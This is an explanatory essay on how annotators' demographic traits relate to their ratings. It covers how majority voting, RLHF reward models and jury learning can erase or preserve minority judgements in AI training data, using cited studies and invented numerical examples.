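*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that when people labelled tweets as sexist or not, 92 per cent of the variation in labels came from differences between the tweets, because some struck most people as sexist and others hardly anyone. Demographic traits and unexplained variation together accounted for the remaining 8 per cent. Gender and age made no significant difference.

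Ethnicity did make a difference. Annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If the comparison group applied the label half the time, African annotators would apply it about 6 per cent of the time. A gap this large can account for no more than 8 per cent of the variation if few of the annotators are African. Similarly, deafness will explain almost none of the variation in a pool with only a few deaf members, even if they judge very differently from everyone else. The share of variation measures how much a trait matters across a particular pool, so it is a poor guide to how far the model is from what a small group wants.

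### From the average to the person

Even a well-established difference between two groups' averages may be little help in predicting the judgement of any one member. Assuming that a group's average holds for each of its members is the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but this does not mean that every white annotator is.

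Suppose deaf and hearing people rate, from 0 to 100, how good they find an answer that gives cochlear implants and sign language equal space. Deaf people average 60 and hearing people 50. Within each group the ratings form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, which means that about two-thirds of people fall within 20 points of their group's average. The two curves overlap heavily:

- About 31 per cent of deaf people rate the answer below the hearing average.
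- If a developer picks one deaf and one hearing person at random, the hearing person gives the higher rating 36 per cent of the time.
- In a pool with equal numbers of each, someone who guesses a person's rating without knowing their group will typically be off by 20.6 points. Knowing the group reduces the error to 20.

Group membership accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation here. It is almost useless for predicting an individual's judgement, but it can still matter a good deal for a pool. If the developer compares three deaf annotators with three hearing ones, the deaf annotators' average will be lower about 27 per cent of the time. With thirty of each, that happens less than 3 per cent of the time, because individual differences cancel out as the numbers grow and the 10-point gap remains. A large quota could therefore shift the average in the expected direction even though many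 of its members don't hold the typical view. A developer who hires one or two deaf people and treats their ratings as the deaf view commits the fallacy.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict real ratings. They took 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans and trained a model to predict each person's rating of comments that person hadn't yet rated. The model had a shared part that processed the comment text and a separate final layer for each annotator. They then inserted layers that everyone in a group shared, such as one for women and one for men. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same sizes.

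The extra group layers did not significantly improve predictions for any group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Predictions of women's ratings, for example, scored 62.23 out of 100 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. However, the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, which may reflect whatever their age or gender would have revealed. A developer who recruits new annotators by demographic group doesn't have those ratings, so this experiment doesn't show whether the group is informative when nothing else is known about a person.

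Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the rater. Demographics improved the predictions a little, and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made almost no further difference.

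The researchers then tested the model on people whose ratings were not in its training data. An annotator's ID can't help predict a new person's ratings, but demographics should help if people of the same age, race, gender and education rate alike. Adding demographics to the text made a negligible improvement. In the earlier test, demographics had helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model had learned to recognise individuals. For example, if only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID would.

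This is fairly strong evidence against using broad demographics to predict one person's ratings on general material. It is less independent of the other studies than it seems, because the offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN and the safety ratings from DICES. A few hundred people may also be too few for a model to learn a weak pattern. Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig and colleagues found the reverse in 2023. In that study, demographics improved predictions, while IDs made them less accurate than using the text alone. The two groups used different data and different designs, and nobody has yet worked out which difference explains the conflict.

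### Whether traits go with values

Demographic traits that predict ratings poorly might still predict people's values, if ratings are a poor measure of those values. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) measured values directly. They studied "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities, with 57 annotators (30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers). Each annotator filled in a questionnaire on five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and then judged how acceptable they found YouTube comments about six celebrities. There was no statistically significant link between a person's moral profile and their gender, age or type of occupation.

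With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The sample was also lopsided, with 36 of the 57 in the youngest generation. When Lo and colleagues sorted people into two moral clusters, 11 per cent of the activists fell into the one that put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, compared with 36 per cent of the students. This hints at a link between activism and values, and people do choose to become activists partly because of their values, whereas they don't choose their age. A developer looking for particular values might therefore learn more from what applicants have chosen to do than from census categories.

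Country may also be more informative than gender or age. In the D3CODE data, most people in the cluster that agreed most strongly with every kind of moral statement came from South Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. Some of that could be a habit of agreeing with questionnaires, since these people endorsed all six kinds of value. The American and European studies mostly compared people who live in the same country and use the same websites, so they can't rule out a link between values and demographic categories such as country.

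### Asking a model to answer as a group

Instead of recruiting people, some researchers tell a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman would. Experiments on this practice test how a group label affects the answers of a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. They can show how people in the group think only where researchers compare the model's answers with answers from those people.

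In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared how far a group's ratings differ from the overall average with how far models' ratings shift when the models are told to answer as a member of that group. They tested 23 models and used ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy by 971 people, converting the five-point scales to run from 0 to 1. On offensiveness, Black annotators' average was 0.052 above the overall average, but telling instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average, but asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but telling the models to answer as an Asian annotator raised their ratings.

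The figure for Black annotators should be treated with caution because it comes from POPQUORN and is subject to the uncertainty that Maurer and colleagues found. The result for women is firmer because POPQUORN has far more women than Black annotators. On the original five-point scale, the prompts produced a gap of about 0.17 points between women and men, which is larger than is plausible given the real ratings. The models seem to have learned that women take more offence than men, and they apply this generalisation to comments that men and women rate almost the same.

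On offensiveness, the demographic prompts moved instruction-tuned models further from the actual ratings of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women than the same models were without a prompt. This is where the prompts did most harm, and where someone might most want to use them. The versions without instruction-tuning moved closer to every group's ratings. They had been rating everything as too offensive, and almost any demographic prompt lowered their ratings, so the improvement didn't come from greater knowledge of the groups.

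A group's values also include which opinions its members tend to hold together. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, point out that a model could report the right level of support for each of two policies but miss that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. They compared models with the answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, to 193 questions in the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political attitudes. They either prompted a model with a group label or used a model that its developers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from members of each group.

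The fine-tuned model came closer to people's answers on individual questions, while prompting did slightly better at matching which answers go together, though neither reproduced the human pattern. Williams and colleagues calculated these patterns from group averages, so the result is more about differences between groups than about how any one person thinks. Still, it is evidence against treating a list of average answers as a group's values. A developer who wants those values is better off asking real members of the group than naming the group in a prompt, even if each member's views are a poor guide to the others'.

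### Ratings that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings often don't express a view the rater holds, though all these studies assume they do. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 work, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they find a treatment more appealing when it is described as having a "90 per cent survival rate" than a "10 per cent mortality rate".

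Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two datasets of the kind developers use. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

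These are extreme cases. When the same person rated two closely similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of the PRISM pairs and 36 per cent of the PluriHarms pairs. The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Those proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

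Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors aren't random, so averaging many ratings won't cancel them out. The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Part of this could be an artefact of the scale. A person who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will look consistent whether or not they have thought harder. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would partly mean removing lenient ones.

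The inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in who was inconsistent. A developer therefore can't avoid the inconsistencies by recruiting from different groups, and has no grounds for blaming them on any group.

Noise makes group membership look less important in the earlier estimates than it is. In the invented example, being deaf or hearing accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. If half the variation within each group was noise that would change from one day to the next, being deaf or hearing would account for about 11 per cent of the stable variation. Demographics may predict ratings so badly partly because noisy ratings are hard to predict from anything.

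The other implication is less favourable to quotas, because two groups may rate differently when they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If deaf annotators read it one way and hearing annotators another, their ratings will differ consistently, so a repeat test won't reveal the misunderstanding. A quota would then change the training data without adding any difference in values, and the remedy would be to make the question clearer.

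### Where groups diverge most

Two groups can differ very little on average and still differ a lot on a few items. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, forty of them about deafness, suppose that deaf and hearing people's ratings differ by 30 points on those forty and not at all on the other 960. The average gap is then only 1.2 points, which greatly understates the difference on the forty items for which a developer might want deaf annotators.

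Some evidence suggests that real differences are concentrated like this. Goyal and colleagues found their effect on identity-related judgements. Davani and colleagues compared the majority ratings of eight regions and found more disagreement on comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation than on a random selection, even though they had drawn the random selection from comments people disagreed about. For instance, most annotators in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found one comment about transgender athletes and students offensive, but most in the other four regions didn't.

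Differences can also cancel out. In the hate-speech data that Maurer and colleagues analysed, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones, so age had no clear effect by itself. In the canceling study, both moral clusters gave comments the same average unacceptability score, 2.03 out of 4. But the cluster that valued loyalty and authority more was harsher on comments about the television host Ellen DeGeneres, at 2.27 against 2.05, and milder on comments about the singer Lizzo.

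Maurer and colleagues also found a hint that women rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men do. They conclude that developers shouldn't average away any systematic difference on such items, and they suggest having many women of different backgrounds rate them. Women's judgement could therefore matter on some comments even though POPQUORN shows no gender gap, because being a woman may make no difference to how people rate most of the comments in it.

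These concentrated effects need more checking than the averages do, because anyone who tests hundreds of combinations of trait and text will find some effects by chance. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators into two equal groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. One result in the hate-speech data, that Hindu annotators gave lower ratings to comments full of slang and misspellings, was due to which comments those annotators happened to receive. The 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues can't show whether these effects are real, because it used a broad mix of toxic comments. They expected group information to help more with comments about the groups concerned, but didn't test this.

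If real gaps are as concentrated as in the 1,000-item example, demographic matching is a better choice than a pool quota. Individual recruits would also represent their group more reliably on the items with large gaps. With a gap of 30 points and the same spread as before, a randomly chosen deaf person would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen hearing person about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when the gap was 10 points. To find out which items have gaps that large, a developer would need enough deaf and hearing people to rate the same items.

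## How combining labels can erase or keep a minority's judgement

Suppose a developer shows annotators answer A, which recommends a cochlear implant as early as possible, and asks whether to flag it as harmful. A deaf annotator flags it with probability 0.8 and a hearing annotator with probability 0.3. In this invented example, the groups clearly differ, but the difference may disappear when the developer combines their labels.

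If deaf people make up a share s of the annotator pool, an annotator picked at random flags the answer with probability 0.3 + 0.5s. A developer that averages many labels gets this figure as its training signal, so every ten percentage points of deaf annotators add five points to the signal. A majority vote behaves differently:

| Deaf share of the pool | Average label | Chance that a majority of 5 flags | Chance that a majority of 101 flags |
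|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 24% | about 0.1% |
| 30% | 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 100% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

As the panel grows, the chance of a flag approaches zero if the deaf share s is below 0.4 and one if it is above 0.4, because a random annotator is more likely than not to flag only when s exceeds 0.4. With a large enough panel, raising the deaf share from 10 to 30 per cent does not change the label, but raising it from 39 to 41 per cent reverses it.

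The share of deaf annotators needed for a majority to flag an answer also varies from item to item, so the same quota can change the majority label on some items but not others. If hearing annotators flagged the answer with probability 0.45, a pool with 15 per cent deaf annotators would be enough. If deaf annotators flagged it with probability 0.45 and hearing ones with 0.3, no quota could produce a majority for flagging, although the groups would still differ.

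The vote on a real item can be close enough for the make-up of the pool to decide the verdict. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation from the DICES data in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully goes along with it. Of the 25 white raters, 36 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters. The pool had racial groups of similar size, and a majority of its raters (61 of 104) called the conversation unsafe. If each group's rate stayed the same, just under half of a pool with the racial mix of the United States would call it unsafe. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, and a few raters either way would change this estimate.

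### Who judges each item

In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of the pool was deaf, random assignment sent most items to three hearing annotators. With five annotators per item, 59 per cent of items still have no deaf annotator, and fewer than 1 per cent have a deaf majority.

The developer could instead fix the number of deaf annotators for each item. Reserving one of the five places for a deaf annotator guarantees that she gives a label, but the others usually outvote her. The chance of a flag is then 30 per cent, about the same as with random assignment from a pool that is 20 per cent deaf. It rises to 49 per cent with two reserved places and 72 per cent with three.

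Fixing the mix does not always require recruiting more deaf people. If each of the earlier project's 1,000 items gets five labels, its ten deaf annotators would supply about 500 labels. Assigning three of them to each of the forty items about deafness would use only 120 of those. The chance of a flag on the implant answer would triple, from 24 to 72 per cent, with the same people doing the same amount of work.

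However, someone has to decide which items concern deafness, and deaf annotators then see more of the material that insults them. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) recommend that affected communities review content about themselves, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats does psychological harm. They recommend making the work voluntary, with proper pay and mental-health support.

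*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes using a language model to decide how to spend a limited labelling budget. The model predicts each group's labels, and the developer then buys more human labels from the groups whose labels the model predicts least accurately. The method can't distinguish a group the model has learned little about from one whose members disagree with each other, so the developer buys extra labels from both.

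With a fixed number of labels, collecting more per item also means covering fewer items, and researchers disagree about the best balance. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 labels per item can make a comparison between two models easier to reproduce. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Both studies measured whether a comparison would give the same result if repeated. A ranking built on one rating per item can't show where deaf and hearing people disagree, even if it is stable.

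### The case for majority rule, and for dropping disagreements

Majority voting is good at removing mistakes. Suppose each of five annotators wrongly flags a harmless answer one time in ten. If a single flag were enough, the developer would flag 41 per cent of harmless answers. With a majority vote, it would flag fewer than 1 per cent. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which uses voting to combine labels from language models, notes that the method needs no training data and cites earlier studies in which voting beat more elaborate statistical methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

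*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) gives conditions under which a majority vote will recover every category, however rare, as the crowd grows. For each category, the crowd must contain enough people who recognise it well to outweigh those who get it wrong. Voting can also be defended as democratic because it counts everyone equally, and any rule that gives deaf annotators more influence gives hearing annotators less.

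Some developers go further and drop items that annotators disagree on, because they think inconsistent labels don't help train the model. The original release of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, left out examples with high disagreement. If a developer whose annotator pool was 10 per cent deaf dropped every three-to-two split, it would lose the implant answer about half the time. When the developer kept the answer, it would be labelled harmless about eight times out of nine.

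The theory holds only if disagreement is mostly error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual labels behind two datasets, and found that annotators preferred different answers in 24 per cent of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39 per cent in MultiPref. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Errors in the answers contributed to 24 per cent of the disagreements sampled from HelpSteer2 and 14 per cent of those from MultiPref. Differences over how long an answer should be were a much more common cause, at 44 and 38 per cent. Most disagreement is therefore not error, but much of it isn't a conflict of moral values either. A developer that discards it will mostly lose information about taste, along with the few items on which a minority has something important at stake.

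Disagreement about hate speech looks more like a difference in standards. Three annotators labelled each post in the HateXplain dataset as hate speech, offensive or normal, and Muhumuza and colleagues found disagreement on almost half the posts. In the test data, the annotators agreed that 43 per cent of the contested posts were at least offensive but disagreed about whether they were hate speech. The annotators also marked the words that justified their labels. On these posts, 58 per cent of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels had marked largely the same words, so they had probably read the post properly and judged it differently.

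The researchers then trained one classifier on majority labels, one on the proportions of annotators choosing each label, and one with a separate output for each annotator. On contested posts, about 70 per cent of each classifier's predictions matched the majority. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers must fix the problem when they collect labels, because changes to training come too late. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a classifier that has learned perfectly that two out of three annotators call a post hateful will still output "hateful" if it has to give one label. The third classifier also averaged its separate outputs into one prediction, which, as the researchers acknowledge, can remove the minority view again. HateXplain has no demographic data, so nobody can tell whether the outvoted annotators came from particular groups.

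*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting usually favours a Western, white, male perspective, and that agreement statistics make this worse because a project can improve its score by removing unusual annotators. Tests of whether AI can replace annotators can also favour the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found in simulations that a model that labelled like the larger group of annotators usually passed such a test. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that labelled like the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer random errors than the humans did.

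A developer can take the vote within each group, which keeps the protection against error without letting one group outvote the other. If three deaf annotators judge the implant answer and two flags are enough, they flag it 90 per cent of the time. If each of them wrongly flags a harmless answer one time in ten, their majority does so only 3 per cent of the time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach. It infers rules from each group's safety ratings and suggests adding a minority group's distinctive rules to those inferred from the majority vote. Because the added rules can only make the system stricter, this can help a group that the majority protects too little, but not one whose ordinary speech the majority wrongly calls unsafe.

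When only one decision is possible, some people's judgement has to be overruled. Courts handle this by issuing a binding majority ruling and recording the dissents. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest that AI systems could do the same. They also want developers to publish every annotator's label, because most major preference datasets either had one annotator per item or released only a combined label.

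### Why averaging may not help

A developer can train on every label instead of taking a majority vote, and Ali and colleagues compared the two approaches. Keeping every label preserves the minority's share in the data, but later steps in training can still remove it.

Suppose that everyone who would flag the implant answer, A, prefers answer B, which gives sign language equal space. With a pool that is 30 per cent deaf, 45 per cent of comparisons favour B. The reward model learns this split quite accurately. The developer then tunes the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), the best policy for this objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to

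π_ref × p^(1/β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability of writing the answer, p is the share of people who prefer it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The small values of β in common use raise people's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. If the reference model wrote A and B equally often and β were 0.1, the tuned model would write B only 12 per cent of the time. It would write B 0.2 per cent of the time if the pool were 10 per cent deaf, and 88 per cent of the time if the pool were half deaf. The average is again close to a majority vote, with the same tipping point. Without any penalty, the model would always write the more popular answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse".

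A strong penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it preserves the reference model's leanings. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes B 1 per cent of the time. Even if 55 per cent of annotators prefer B, the tuned model will write it 1.2 per cent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also reports this kind of collapse in experiments on two small language models.

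Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. With more than two answers, the model's ranking of any two therefore depends on which other answers the developer includes.

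In the pool that is 30 per cent deaf, A beats B by 55 to 45, so the reward model ranks A first. Now the developer adds answer C, a rambling version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the people who prefer B to A also prefer C to A. A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with B and 55 per cent with C. B wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 72.5 per cent. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind and the deaf share of the pool is the same.

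Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants A to win could rank B below C, even though she prefers B to C.

### Comparisons conceal how much people care

In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of customers lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20 per cent gain ten, mentioning them has an average benefit of 1.2 points. But answers that mention them lose 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. A quota of annotators matching the customer base would produce the same result, because the 20 per cent have no way to show that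 they care ten times as much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from pooled comparisons, no matter how many there are. But they think it could be dangerous for developers to simply follow whoever feels most strongly. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that a developer can see where people may disagree.

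Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could give people to the average satisfaction the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average satisfaction they could have had.

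Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and people tend to choose the answer that satisfies them more, with some randomness. A number k sets how consistent they are. When k is 5, someone whose satisfaction is 1 with one answer and 0 with another chooses the first 99.3 per cent of the time. If the difference is 0.5, she still chooses it 92.4 per cent of the time. Doubling the strength of her preference hardly changes her choices, so comparisons contain little information about how strong it is.

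A numerical version of their proof shows the effect on a minority. Suppose 11 per cent of people get 1 unit of satisfaction from answer D and none from any other answer. The remaining 89 per cent get none from D and 0.05 units from each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses D, and the majority is only slightly more likely to reject it than to choose it, so D wins about half its comparisons. The other answers also win about half of theirs. The data therefore make all the answers look equally good, although D gives people about 2.5 times as much satisfaction on average as any other answer.

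No method that collects one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below that figure when k is 5. In general, the limit is (k/2) × (1 + e^−k)/(1 − e^−k), or roughly k/2 when k is large. RLHF does worse, with a distortion that can reach at least about k even without a limit on how far the model may move from its reference. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. The reward model is fitted mostly to the most frequent comparisons, and if these involve an answer that the tuned model can hardly ever write, the reward model's scores for the remaining answers may be badly wrong.

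Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for the mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. But with only two answers and no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, it still always picks the one that most people prefer. These results describe worst cases, and the theory doesn't estimate how much satisfaction people lose with real chatbots.

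Knowing who belongs to which group makes a better result possible. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that can answer different groups of users differently, and extend the guarantee to every group at once. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

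The accuracy of this guarantee depends on how many members of the group the developer samples, not on their share of the pool. Four times as many deaf annotators would roughly halve the error for deaf users, whatever the number of hearing annotators. But the method also requires a way to identify deaf users when they use the model, and it can't help where everyone has to get the same answer.

### Letting the developer choose the jury

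*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer state explicitly whose judgement counts. Its system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men with a given racial mix. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every member's rating and takes the median verdict. The developer can also vary the jury by topic, for example by giving half the seats to women when a comment concerns women. The developer can therefore set the mix for every comment without hiring new annotators, but the system predicts the jurors' votes instead of asking them.

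The researchers trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each with five toxicity ratings. They then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the results from 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original annotations implied. On average, the juries reached a different decision from a standard classifier on 13.6 per cent of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46 per cent of the time about the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37 per cent for the rest.

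Some of the 13.6 per cent of decisions that changed probably did so because the jury system, a different model from the standard classifier, predicted ratings better, rather than because of the jury's composition. On a set of comments with ten ratings each, the jury system's error in predicting the average rating was 0.27 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, even though the jury had the same members as the original panel. A fairer test would compare two juries of different composition within the same system.

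Changing one seat can also reverse a jury's verdict. With four deaf jurors out of twelve, an average of 47 per cent of the jury would flag the implant answer, and with five, 51 per cent would. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict, so a developer can at least see when the result is this close. They acknowledge that a developer could pick a prejudiced jury or blame the jury for the developer's own decisions, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition.

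Later work has mostly improved the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model that uses annotators' demographics and matches or beats jury learning on every dataset tested, while training about twice as fast. Its advantage was greatest on safety ratings, where annotators agreed least. Better predictions bring a jury's output closer to its members' own judgements, but the developer still has to choose the members.

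### When all the answers are alike

Annotators can't choose a view that nobody shows them, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, and no rule for combining labels removes that limit. If both answers on the screen recommend surgery first, deaf and hearing annotators will choose between them on length or style. The two groups' choices then no longer differ, so the share of deaf annotators in the pool makes no difference under any rule.

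*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four possible answers and chose a favourite. For most requests, two answers reflected opposite values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama, Meta's language model. The values came from two scales that researchers use to compare countries. One contrasts secular with traditional values, and the other self-expression with economic and physical security. For instance, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might draw on the person's faith.

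People's preferences differed widely within every country, but 21 language models given the same requests in English almost always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of participants. Developers usually sample a model several times to produce answers for annotators to compare, but this added little variety. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30 per cent contained one that emphasised security.

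To remedy this, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded one rose to 53 per cent.

They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They took requests from PRISM, whose annotators were recruited with demographic balance in mind, and had an AI judge choose the answer closer to a particular value. They then fine-tuned models on these choices by three methods, including direct preference optimization. The tuned model beat the original on that value about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the answers came from one model asked for variety, but barely more often than chance when they came from ordinary sampling,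 even from 21 different models.

The experiment shows that training can miss a value completely, even when every label favours it, if the answers hardly differ on that value. A quota can't correct this, because even perfectly recruited annotators could only favour the value every time, as the AI judge did. The judge also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that real religious or security-minded people would have liked the tuned models better.

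The team used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same set of answers for 2,582 of the requests. PRISM had one annotator per request, so a disagreement between two groups about the same answer would not appear in its data.

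## What happens to a model when different people train it

Ali and colleagues tested whether differences between groups' ratings affect the trained model. They trained separate models for three pairs of groups, using the ratings from their 1,095 American and German participants.

All their prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed at least slightly on 85 per cent of the answers.

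The researchers tested 70 possible links between a demographic trait and a type of rating. Seven were significant at about the 1 per cent level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one, so most or all of these gaps are probably real. For three gaps found in the survey, the researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from the two groups. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave each of the models' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present (1) or absent (0).

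| Raters compared | Gap in their ratings | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower | The model trained by women was 0.035 less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher | The model trained by liberals scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
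| White and Black participants | Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher | The model trained by White participants scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

The gaps between groups look larger in odds than they are. If women called an answer toxic half the time, men would call it toxic about 45 per cent of the time. If White participants called an answer emotionally aware half the time, Black participants would call it that about 59 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini rated about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware when it was trained on liberals' ratings than when it was trained on conservatives' ratings.

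Each group difference appeared only in the trait being rated. Replacing men's toxicity ratings with women's had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and replacing conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness with liberals' had no significant effect on toxicity. This is a little surprising, because the two traits usually changed together in training. Tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 0.083 and also cut toxicity by about 0.146. If the liberals' influence had worked the same way, their model would have been about 0.086 less toxic than the conservatives', a gap the experiment should have been able to detect. The liberals' ratings seem to have changed something specific to emotional awareness.

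### How large the effect is

Tuning on the full set of toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models. Using only women's ratings instead of only men's changed it by 0.035, about a seventh as much. The choice of raters mattered relatively more for emotional awareness, where the gaps of 0.049 and 0.046 were more than half the 0.083 gain from tuning on everyone's ratings. These proportions are rough because the group models had less data than the models trained on everyone. Only 138 participants were Black, so each side of that comparison had at most 690 ratings.

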